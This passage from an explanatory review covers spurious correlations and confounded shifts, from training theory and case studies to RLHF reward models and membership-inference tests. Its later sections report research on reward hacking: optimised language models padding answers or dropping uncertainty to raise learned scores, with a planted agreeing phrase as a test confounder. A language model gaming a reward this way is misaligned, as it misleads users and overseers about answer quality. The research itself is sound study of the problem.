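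The other cause, **statistical skew**, comes from gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. At the start, all examples influence the step about equally. If the trace matches the label with probability p, the first step in its weight is proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p is 0.9. Later steps can undo this, but they shrink as the model gets more examples right. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the trace's contribution, relative to the signal's, falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, halving the contribution left at t = 1,000 would take until about t = 1,000,000. Any real training run therefore stops before the dependence is gone, even in the task with four corners, where endless training would remove it.

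To separate this effect from geometric skew, they made two copies of a set of images and added a trace that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the matching images until there were 10 for every contradicting image. Duplicates leave the geometry unchanged because they add no new points to separate. But neural networks trained on the duplicated data depended more on the trace, both for handwritten digits and for photographs of objects.

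### Memorising the rare cells

An overparameterised model is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example without error. It can follow the trace in the common cells and memorise the exceptions, so the problem doesn't show in its training error. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that training favours whichever solution requires less memorising.

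The simulation had 3,000 examples, 10% of them in the rare cells. A model that follows the trace has to memorise about 300 examples. The signal was noisier, and a rough calculation from its noise level suggests that even the best rule based on it would get about 16% of the examples wrong, so a model that follows the signal would have to memorise about 480. With equal cells, following the trace would mean memorising 1,500 examples, so following the signal would require less memorising. The results were consistent with these estimates. With 10% in the rare cells, the largest models had an error of about 55% on their worst cell, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. With equal cells, larger models did better than small ones.

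Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs of celebrities, where the label was blonde or non-blonde hair and the confounder was gender. The smallest network had an error of 25.6% on its worst cell. Networks large enough to fit the training data had worst-cell errors above 60%, even though their average error was lower than the smallest network's.

Sagawa and colleagues, however, had trained these networks with more weight on each example in a rare cell, so that every cell counted equally. Without this reweighting, both small and large models did badly on their worst cell. Increasing model size removed the benefit of reweighting. In theory, this happens for linear classifiers that can separate the training data because long training leads to the same max-margin classifier, whatever the weights of the examples. Removing examples from the common cells does change that classifier.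 This fits Tan and colleagues' later finding that balancing the training data was the most effective remedy they tested.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, add an explanation based on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that usually improves predictions when data are limited. They studied linear regression in which the outcome depends only on the signal and random noise. With enough data and no penalty, the model's dependence on the trace averages zero. A penalty on squared weights changes this, because spreading weight over two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. Under certain conditions on the data, they proved that the best penalty for familiar data lies in a range where the dependence is positive and still grows as the penalty increases. A developer who tunes the penalty on familiar data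 will therefore get a model that uses the trace.

Bombari and Mondelli's result also covers a simple kind of overparameterised model in which only the last layer is trained. Such a model behaves like linear regression with an added penalty, even if the developer sets none. They offer this as a reason why a two-layer neural network in their experiments depended on the trace with almost no regularisation, while ordinary linear regression did not.

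### What the model learns first

Many traces are also simpler than the signal. Blue water looks much the same in every picture, while boats differ. When Bombari and Mondelli made the backgrounds of boat and truck pictures less regular, their models depended less on the backgrounds.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed how a network learns the simpler feature first. In their task, the label depends on whether two binary inputs differ (the signal), so neither input is informative by itself. A third input, the trace, matches the label in most examples. They trained a two-layer network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small batch of examples. The weights on the trace grew exponentially fast at first. Once the network confidently classified the common cells, where the trace matches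 the label, the gradients became small and the weights on the signal hardly grew. Without the trace, the same amount of training data would have been enough to learn the signal. Instead, as the number of inputs increases, accuracy approaches 100% in the common cells and 0% in the rare ones.

Their proof requires the share of the rare cells to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. If the share stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network does eventually learn the signal but also keeps the trace. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also includes a proof that, in a simplified model of how neural networks learn, the network learns the trace faster early in training.

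The strength of the effect depends on the training method. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares SGD with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. On artificial data with a complex signal and a simple trace, networks trained with Adam learned more of the signal, depended less on the trace and had higher test accuracy than those trained with SGD. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) argues that larger steps also reduce dependence on the trace, in tasks where the signal determines the label and the trace does not. Neither Adam nor larger steps change which features lower the average loss on the training data.

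### Larger and pretrained models

Making a model larger does not reliably reduce its dependence on traces. The broadest recent evidence is *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), which tested 194 models that had learned to match images with text. Without further training, the models classified each image by choosing the description that matched it best.

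Sarridis and colleagues measured general accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and worst-group accuracy on two sets with confounders. One was the hair-colour task. The other, UrbanCars, asks whether a car is an urban or a country type, and both the background and a second object can mislead the model. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean that models with more parameters or more data always did better:

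| | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, hair colour | Worst group, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

They also made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of them. On UrbanCars, its worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, but it was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13. This is stronger evidence that size doesn't help on this task than that it hurts.

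Training data seems to matter more. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the models in these averages also differ in design. Models trained on filtered data also did better in comparisons that held the type of model fixed.

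None of this measures what happens when a developer trains a pretrained model further on confounded data. Ding and colleagues provide a little evidence for text. They trained simple classifiers on the clinical notes, representing each note by either its words or the output of a pretrained language model. Both kinds of classifier got worse as α moved away from its training value in one direction. At the far end, they scored below versions that adjusted for the source, by 0.02 to 0.04 with words and by 0.04 to 0.06 with the pretrained model (on a scale from 0 to 1). Pretraining therefore gave no visible protection, though the language model was small. The data used after pretraining may matter more. Tan and colleagues report a 2024 finding by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that pretrained models became much more robust with further training on a small balanced dataset than on a large imbalanced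 one.

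## How the frequencies change over time and across groups

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers changed the link between confounder and label by choosing which examples to include. In ordinary use, elections, epidemics and new computer systems change it, usually along with many other things, so a model may get worse over time for reasons other than a confounded shift. Showing that a confounded shift is responsible requires a record of the confounder, a measured change in its link with the label, and errors that follow this change, and few real cases have all three.

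### A change of government in Canada

In Canada, the link between party and government status reversed suddenly and completely when the governing and opposition parties swapped roles. Hirst, Riabinin and Graham (2010), in *Party status as a confound in the automatic classification of political speech*, used this reversal to study classifiers that predict politicians' ideology from their speeches. They suspected that the classifiers were really recognising who was in government and who was in opposition, so they trained on one Parliament and tested on another in which the roles were reversed.

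A longer account, Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues (2014), in *Text to ideology or text to party status?*, gives the details. The Liberals governed during the 36th Parliament (the speeches are from 1997 to 2000) and the Conservatives during the 39th (2006 to 2008). For each liberal or conservative member, the researchers joined everything the member said into one document and trained a classifier on its words. The results below are for the English text of question period, when opposition members mostly put hostile questions to ministers:

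| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy of always naming the larger side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36th Parliament | 36th Parliament | 96.9% | 65.5% |
| 39th Parliament | 39th Parliament | 88.3% | 55.8% |
| 36th Parliament | 39th Parliament | 43.3% | 55.8% |
| 39th Parliament | 36th Parliament | 34.5% | 65.5% |

Hirst and colleagues argue that this fall is far too large for new topics of debate to explain, but the accuracy figures alone don't establish that. A classifier that recognised only government status would assign nearly everyone to the wrong side after the swap, so it should score close to 0%. The two scores are instead close to 44.2% and 34.5%, which a classifier would get by assigning every member to the side that was larger in its training data. Unfamiliar vocabulary could also produce that result, because the classifier would have few words it could use to tell the sides apart.

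The words themselves are better evidence. Of the ten words most typical of liberals in the 36th Parliament, four ("member", "we", "bloc" and "québécois") were among the ten most typical of conservatives in the 39th. "Prime", as in "prime minister", went from first on the conservative list to second on the liberal one. Hirst and colleagues also added the left-wing opposition parties to the conservatives in the 36th Parliament, which ought to make a classifier of ideology less accurate. Accuracy hardly changed, at 95.6%, but in the equivalent test in the 39th Parliament it fell from 88.3% to 78.2%.

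Party did have some detectable effect of its own. When Hirst and colleagues trained on both Parliaments together, using only members who had sat in one of them, accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 51.9% for always naming the larger side. But for members who had sat in both, accuracy was 66.9%, barely above the 64.0% for naming the larger side. So the confounding is well established here, but it is less certain how much of the collapse it caused.

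Landeiro and Culotta used the same two Parliaments to test methods of adjustment. In their training data, every liberal was in government and every conservative in opposition, so the correlation between party and government status was 1, while in the test data it was −1. Because two of the four combinations of party and status were missing from the training data, they could not use it to separate the words associated with party from those associated with status. They therefore added members of the 39th Parliament to the training data a few at a time, retrained, and tested on other members of that Parliament.

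With five new members, discarding examples until all four cells were the same size worked best, beating the other methods by 5 to 15 percentage points. A strong form of back-door adjustment overtook it at 58 new members and finished about 1 point ahead. Ordinary logistic regression, which ignores the confounder, improved much more slowly but eventually matched the discarding method. Landeiro and Culotta conclude that, after an extreme and sudden shift, it may be best to discard much of the older data until enough new examples arrive.

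### Topics in the US Congress

The change was slower among members of the US Congress on Twitter. Landeiro and Culotta collected 977,000 tweets by 520 members, from January 2013 to August 2016, and predicted each member's party. The confounder was whether a tweet was about healthcare, which they determined from a keyword list. They trained models on four-week periods from the last twelve weeks of 2013 and tested them on four-week periods from 2014 onwards. Each dataset had equal numbers of tweets from the two parties, and nobody in the training data appeared in the matching test data, so a model couldn't succeed by recognising individuals.

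They measured the shift as the correlation between topic and party in the training data minus the correlation in the test data. The difference ranged from about −0.1 to 0.4, compared with about −1.6 to 1.6 in the experiments where they controlled the mix. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the model finds. Ordinary logistic regression scored 0.785 with no shift and 0.64 when the difference was 0.4. The adjusted model scored about the same as logistic regression with no shift and about 8 points higher when the difference was 0.4.

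Changing vocabulary could explain part of the fall from 0.785 to 0.64. Politicians discussed different bills and candidates in 2016 than in 2013, and test sets with a large shift may tend to be the later ones. Landeiro and Culotta did not hold the time gap constant, so their results do not separate the effect of vocabulary from the effect of the shift.

The adjusted model is a partial control. It was trained on the same tweets and tested on the same sets as the unadjusted model, so words going out of use would have hurt it too. Its 8-point lead is therefore good evidence that the confounder mattered. The adjusted model still lost about 6 points, which could be due to new vocabulary or incomplete adjustment. Resampling the later tweets until topic and party were as strongly correlated as in 2013 would help separate the effects, because a change in that correlation could not explain any remaining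 drop.

Large shifts also don't seem to have been typical. Across all the test sets, the adjusted model's median score was only slightly higher than logistic regression's, although its scores varied less.

### Year and region in satellite images

Time and place can also interact, so that a model ages well in one region and badly in another. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying natural shifts, includes satellite images that a model has to sort into 62 types of building or land use. The training set has 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013. The table shows an ordinary model's accuracy on new locations from the same years and from 2016 to 2018:

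| Region | 2002–2013 | 2016–2018 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |

Average accuracy fell from 59.7% to 53.0%. Africa was the second-best region in the earlier period, so a developer who checked every region before deployment would have found nothing wrong there. A shortage of African training images doesn't fully explain Africa's low accuracy on later images. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which uses the same split, also reports that Africa was generally the worst region on those images, although Oceania had fewer training examples.

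Some of the loss came from the age of the training data. When *WILDS* replaced half of the training images with images from 2013 to 2018, accuracy on the later images was at least 48.6% in every region, so accuracy in Africa recovered at least 16 of the 37 points it had lost. The rest of the loss may have occurred because the later African images are harder to classify, or because the remaining old training images still lowered the model's accuracy.

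It is only an inference that region acted as a confounder. *WILDS* suggests that differences in labels are part of the cause, because the African images include far more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than the others. But a lasting difference between regions can't explain why a model that did well in Africa later did badly there. The mix of labels within Africa, or the look of each type of building, would have to change. *WILDS* found no comparable change in labels between the two periods, but it compared all regions together, and Africa supplies so few images that a large change there might hardly show.

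They also considered whether a new satellite sensor, introduced in 2014, had caused the decline, since a model could have learned to depend on the look of the older images. But accuracy declined gradually, with no sharp drop when the new sensor arrived.

### Differences between groups at one time

A confounder can also separate groups within a single period. Another dataset in *WILDS* contains 450,000 comments on online articles, with labels for whether each comment is toxic and whether it mentions any of eight identities. The subject of a comment affects both its words and how likely it is to be toxic. The table gives the share of toxic comments for each identity, calculated from the counts in the test data, and the accuracy of a model that the researchers had trained to do equally well on toxic and non-toxic comments:

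| Identity mentioned | Share of comments that are toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |
| Female | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Other religions | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Male | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Muslim | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| LGBTQ | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| White | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Black | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |

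The more often comments about a group are toxic, the more often the model wrongly flags harmless comments about that group. A model that used the subject of a comment as evidence of toxicity would produce this pattern. Currently, about 43% of the flagged comments that mention Black people are harmless. That share would rise to about 76% on a site where only 10% of comments mentioning Black people were toxic, if the model's accuracy on both the toxic and the harmless ones stayed the same.

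Some groups' comments may be harder to judge, so the data don't prove that the subject is the reason. *WILDS* raises this possibility, noting that annotators might disagree more about some groups than others. The dataset also covers too short a period to show how these frequencies change as online discussion does.

Poverty mapping has a similar problem in a third *WILDS* dataset, where a model estimates the wealth of places in 23 African countries from satellite images. Urban places are richer than rural ones on average, so recognising towns helps the model estimate wealth. In countries absent from the training data, the correlation between estimated and actual wealth was 0.78 overall but only 0.45 among rural places. Part of this difference is expected, since wealth varies less within rural areas than between town and countryside. Even so, the model would be much less useful for comparing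 villages than its overall score suggests.

The move to new countries also caused some of the loss. A model trained on the same total number of images, but from all the countries, scored 0.60 on the weaker of the urban and rural groups. One possible cause is that the signs of wealth differ between countries. In Kenya and Uganda, a metal roof indicates a richer household than a thatched roof, but the reverse might be true elsewhere.

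### A hospital model and COVID-19

An epidemic can change a hospital's mix of patients within weeks. The Epic Sepsis Model gives hospital staff early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses reported that there were too many.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at hospitals in four health systems. They compared the week three weeks before each hospital's first case with the week three weeks after it:

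| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients who triggered an alert | 9% | 21% |

Two changes contributed to the rise from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were missing. If none of them would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share to 14%. The rest of the rise came from 410 additional alerts a day.

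Wong and colleagues found a change in the mix of patients and a heavier burden of alerts, but they did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is an inference that its predictions became wrong. Confounding could have had that effect. COVID-19 causes fever and rapid breathing, which also occur in bacterial sepsis, so these signs may have become weaker evidence of the condition that the model was meant to find. But many of the additional alerts may have been correct, since more than a quarter of the patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

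*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a slower change in sepsis prediction. A model was trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Of every 100 new patients, about 11 had sepsis. At an alert threshold of 10% risk, the model missed one more of these 11 than its earlier performance suggested, and gave 7 more false alarms among the other 89. This loss is much smaller than the Canadian one, and the comparison doesn't identify its cause.

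### Winter and Google Flu Trends

From 2008 to 2015, Google Flu Trends estimated how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness from how often people searched for certain terms. Its developers chose those terms from 50 million candidates by how well they matched only 1,152 data points. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) explain that this method was likely to pick out terms unrelated to flu, such as searches about high-school basketball, which rise and fall with the flu because both peak in winter. The developers removed such terms by hand, but Lazer and colleagues still describe the first version as part flu detector and part winter detector.

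The season is the confounder here because it affects both what people search for and how many of them have the flu. In 2009, a new strain, H1N1, spread in the United States in spring, outside the usual flu season. This changed the link between season and flu, which is a confounding shift. The shift plausibly explains why Google Flu Trends missed the outbreak, but this is inferred from the choice of search terms and the timing of the error. People may also search differently during a pandemic.

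In the better-known failure that followed, the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Season can't explain this, because the estimates were too high in summer as well as winter. Lazer and colleagues point to changes in Google's search engine, which had begun to suggest related searches. These suggestions could increase searches for flu terms by people who weren't ill. That would change how the data were generated without changing the link between season and flu.

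### New recording systems

Hospitals also change how they collect data. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues studied intensive-care records from a hospital that replaced its record-keeping system in 2008. They trained models on earlier patients and tested them on later ones. After the replacement, one model's score for ranking patients by risk of death fell by 0.29, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

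Most of that loss came from the change in recording system, not from the patients. The two systems stored the same measurements under different codes, so the model no longer received the features it had learned to use. When the researchers grouped the codes by their medical meaning, the score fell by only 0.06. The recording system affected the inputs, but a confounder must also be linked to the label, and the experiment did not show that link. If a hospital had introduced the new system first on the wards with the sickest patients, the codes would have been correlated with the risk of death, making the system a confounder.

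### New malware and the share of malware

Malware authors deliberately change their programs to evade detectors. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) tested three Android malware detectors on 129,000 apps spanning three years, about 10% of them malicious. It found that the F1 scores of up to 0.99 reported in earlier work were too high, for two reasons that correspond to two kinds of shift.

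The first reason was that many tests mixed apps from all years, so a detector could learn from malware that appeared later than the malware it had to detect. When the researchers trained only on older apps and tested on newer ones, the detectors got worse as the gap grew. Some new malware belongs to new families, which are groups of programs that share code. A new family has no examples in the training data, so reweighting the old examples can't represent it. This makes the change more than a subgroup shift, in which existing families only become more or less common.

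The second reason was the share of malware. When malicious apps are rarer, a smaller share of a detector's warnings are correct, even if the detector recognises malicious and harmless apps just as well as before. This is label shift and involves no confounder.

A confounder can enter through the way researchers assemble a dataset. If the malicious apps in a malware dataset are mostly old and the harmless ones mostly new, an app's age predicts its label. A detector could tell old apps from new ones because new apps use functions that older versions of Android lacked. It could then score well by detecting age, and fail on new malware. For this reason, Pendlebury and colleagues require the malicious and harmless apps in each test to come from the same period. They show that detectors lose accuracy over time, but not how much of the loss comes from confounding by age.

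### Feedback from a model's own use

A model can also cause the shift itself when people act on its predictions and the results enter the next dataset. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated this with a published algorithm for predicting where crime will occur. They applied it to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The algorithm directed officers mainly to neighbourhoods that already had many recorded offences, although survey-based estimates suggested drug use was spread much more evenly across the city.

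Police presence is the confounder in this case. Officers record more offences where they patrol, so their presence affects both the past records used as the model's input and the later records used as its label. In their simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that sending officers to a place would increase the offences recorded there by 20%. As the simulation continued, the predicted difference between targeted and other places grew, even though the simulation did nothing to widen the difference in underlying crime. Because the 20% is an assumption, the study shows that feedback can happen but not how strong it was in any city.

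In medicine, feedback can work in the opposite direction. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40% of patients with certain signs develop sepsis, compared with 15% of other patients. A model raises alerts for the first group, doctors treat these patients early, and only 10% of them now develop sepsis. In the new data, patients with the signs have a lower rate of sepsis than patients without them. A model retrained on these data without a record of the early treatment would stop raising the alerts that had kept the patients safe. The more cases of sepsis the original alerts prevented, the more the retrained model would underestimate the risk to patients who have the signs and are not treated early.

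### How large the losses are in 2026

Recent measurements cover longer periods and more kinds of model than the cases above, but they don't test for confounding. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models on all data up to a given date and tested them on every later period. The models predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews, the subjects of scientific papers from their titles and abstracts, and the sex of American high-school students from yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013.

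On the portraits, the most accurate networks scored about 92.8% on the training period and about 79% on later years. The simplest network lost only 7.1 points, but from a starting score of about 69.3%. Networks pretrained on other images lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points when the researchers trained only a final layer on the portraits. On the reviews, the average squared error, with each star rating counting equally, rose by up to 0.128, to about 0.82. Models trained on only the earliest reviews did worse, with an average rise of 0.242 for one type of network. On the scientific papers, most models lost only 2.7 to 3.4 points on a ranking score that had been about 97% to 98%.

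Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model accurate in its own period are often the first to stop working. But on average, the accurate networks were far better on later portraits than the simplest one, which scored about 62%. Their advantage disappeared only over the longest gaps. The models were also small by current standards, and most of those used for the text tasks shared the same pretrained representation.

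The portraits also show that a model can get less accurate over time even without an important confounder. The year affects hairstyles, clothes and picture quality, but it is hardly linked to the label, because the share of male and female students is roughly the same throughout. The way men and women looked, P(X|Y), did change, so a model that relied on the hairstyles of one decade would fail in another even with a constant mix of students.

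Part of a measured loss in accuracy may occur because the later data are harder to classify. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared old models with models trained on data from the test period. For one method on the yearbook portraits, accuracy around 1970 was 99% on familiar data but 77% on later data. The old model kept about 90% of the accuracy of a newly trained one, which implies that the new model scored about 86%. So roughly 13 of the 22 points lost reflect harder portraits, and 9 reflect an outdated model.

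Iovine and colleagues used satellite images from the same source as those in *WILDS* and found that models trained in the ordinary way were 31.9% accurate within the training period and 25.7% accurate later. Averaged over training years, the older models were 74.6% as accurate as models trained on the later periods. These accuracies are much lower than those in *WILDS*, partly because each model was trained on a single year of images, so the two are not directly comparable.

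It is harder to say how common such losses are than how large they can be. *WILDS* chose datasets on which models got much worse, and left out others with real shifts but no large drop in performance. The yearbook portraits became a standard test for similar reasons. Estimating how common the losses are would require a representative sample of models in actual use, with labels collected after deployment. But the 2026 measurements all come from public datasets that researchers had already selected for their changes over time.

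## Reward models and tests of language models

Most of the shifts described so far came from outside the model, but developers of language models can cause one themselves by training a model to write whatever a second, learned model scores highly. Confounding also affects tests of language models, because the date of a text can reveal the answer in some common tests.

### How a reward model learns from preferences

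Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to give each answer a score, r, that predicts their choices. The usual formula is

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2))

so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the model they started with.

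Suppose longer answers are usually better in these comparisons, because someone who knows a subject has more to write about it. Length then helps to predict people's choices, so ordinary training makes the reward model use it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describe a different case, where length affects people's choices directly because they favour it for its own sake. Besides length, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures other such features: paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type and words repeated from the question. Reward models can also give longer answers lower scores, as ordinary ones did on maths problems in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026).

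### How optimisation changes the frequencies

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use a standard result for where the second stage ends if the optimisation is perfect:

P_new(answer) ∝ P_old(answer) × e^(r/β)

This has the same form as the earlier reweighting of cells, except that the reward model now sets the factors.

Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard (the figures are invented). The language model's answers to easy questions are all good, and 80% of them are long. Its answers to hard questions are all poor, and 20% are long. The reward model looks only at length, and its scores make long answers 16 times as common relative to short ones:

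| Answers | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Good and long | 40% | 49% |
| Good and short | 10% | 1% |
| Poor and long | 10% | 40% |
| Poor and short | 40% | 10% |

The average score has risen, but still only half of the answers are good. Question difficulty is the confounder. Before optimisation, 80% of long answers were good, so preferring them made sense, but now only 55% are. This drop would not show up in the original comparisons, because their answers are from before the change.

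Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that optimising a wrongly learned reward tends to take a system away from the data the reward was learned from, so the system scores high on the learned reward but low on the true one. Noise in the stated preferences and irrelevant features made the problem worse.

### How much of the gain is length

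Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the effect of length in three collections of preferences. They sorted answers from before and after the second stage into bands of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and compared scores within each band. Any improvement within a band can't come from a move to longer bands:

| | Web questions | Technical questions | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
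| Average length before | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average length after | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. For web questions, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% with the real reward model. In the other two collections, the length formula did 1 point better than the reward model.

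The judges may favour long answers themselves, but length alone doesn't explain their preferences. On web questions, the length formula produced answers averaging only 118 tokens. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but the judges preferred those in only 48% of cases. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model made the answers more descriptive instead of repetitive. So the experiments show that length produced most of the gain in score in two of the three collections, but not that the longer answers were worse.

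### Removing the dependence on length

Singhal and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model. Balancing the comparisons by length cut the correlation between length and score from 0.72 to −0.13 on web questions, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On the dialogues, balancing only cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. Adding artificial comparisons worked better on web questions, cutting the correlation to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy.

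*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) describes training a second model alongside the reward model to absorb the effect of length. This lowered the correlation from 0.39 to 0.30 for one language model and from 0.18 to 0.15 for another. However, it isn't clear that the correlation should be zero, because people often prefer detailed answers and some ask for them, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes.

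Wang and colleagues add a penalty to the reward model's training whenever the distribution of scores differs between groups of answers, such as short and long ones. One version compares all answers, and another compares preferred and rejected answers separately. To test both, they planted a confounder. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer in 80% of training comparisons and the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained language models against each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which all 50 answers contained the phrase:

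| Reward model | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% |
| Penalty over all answers | 62.6% |
| Separate penalties | 19.8% |

This measures how often the model used the phrase, not whether its answers were correct. In another experiment, the models had to classify reviews as positive or negative. On film reviews, separate penalties cut accuracy from about 74% to about 59%, while the penalty over all answers raised it to about 88%. On restaurant reviews, models trained with either penalty scored above 94%, compared with 59% to 79% for the ordinary model. A developer would therefore need data from after the shift to know which penalty to use.

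### Adding ties

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways DPO picks up an irrelevant feature. Preferred answers may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may be correlated with something that does matter. Both are properties of the distribution, so collecting more comparisons from the same distribution doesn't help.

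Moya and colleagues' remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in irrelevant features, with the winner picked at random. If the model's implied scores for the two answers differ by m, training on the tie shrinks the gap on average, with an expected gradient proportional to tanh(m/2) for a given difference in features. The expected gradient is zero when the scores are equal and levels off when m is large, so they choose the ties with the largest gaps.

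In one test, a small language model had to recommend one of two hotels. Seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, went with better hotels in training and with worse ones in the test. Accuracy on the reversed data was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, the safer of two answers usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

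Moya and colleagues could make suitable ties because they controlled the irrelevant features. To make them in ordinary preference data, someone would have to change an answer's length or tone without changing its quality, and Moya and colleagues leave open how to do that reliably. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) proposes labelling each tie against the bias instead of at random. This cancels the average difference in style at the start of training, but not the correlation between style and content.

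### When the dependence moves to another feature

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) points out that many remedies correct one named feature. Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens to the other features. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against a widely used type of reward model, subtracting up to 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. Under the strongest penalty, the average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%.

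Without the length penalty, the same training left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The mechanism is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models give higher scores to confident wording, so a model that can't raise its score with longer answers raises it by leaving out expressions of uncertainty. Shorter answers might also be less accurate because they leave less room to work out the answer.

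They prove that no measurement on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the dependence elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome depends on which answers the optimised model writes, and the fixed set may not represent them. They also re-examined a published correction for length. With all prompts pooled, it had reduced the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037, but among answers to the same prompt, the four best reward models now favoured shorter ones.

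Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published studies of remedies had enough evidence to certify success. Their demanding standard requires measuring both true quality and a list of other features in the optimised model's answers. Twelve of the studies reported better answers after optimisation, so a remedy that wasn't certified may still have worked.

### Date as a confounder in membership tests

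A membership test is meant to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Researchers use these tests to look for copyrighted works or exam questions in that data. Most methods use the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's words, since training on a text should raise them.

To evaluate a method for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, researchers need texts known to be in the data (members) and texts known not to be (non-members). When a developer keeps the data secret, researchers have often used older texts as members and texts published after training as non-members. The date is then a confounder, as an app's age can be in a malware dataset. A method that detected only the date would score well but couldn't show whether a developer had used a particular old book.

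Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested this with methods that don't use the language model. WikiMIA, a popular test set, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events from 2023 onwards as non-members. Das and colleagues extracted the dates in each text and classified it as a member if the latest date was before 2023. This rule found 52.3% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. The best published method with access to a model found 43.2%.

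A classifier based on all the words did better still. The table compares the strongest blind method with the best published one on four of their eight test sets:

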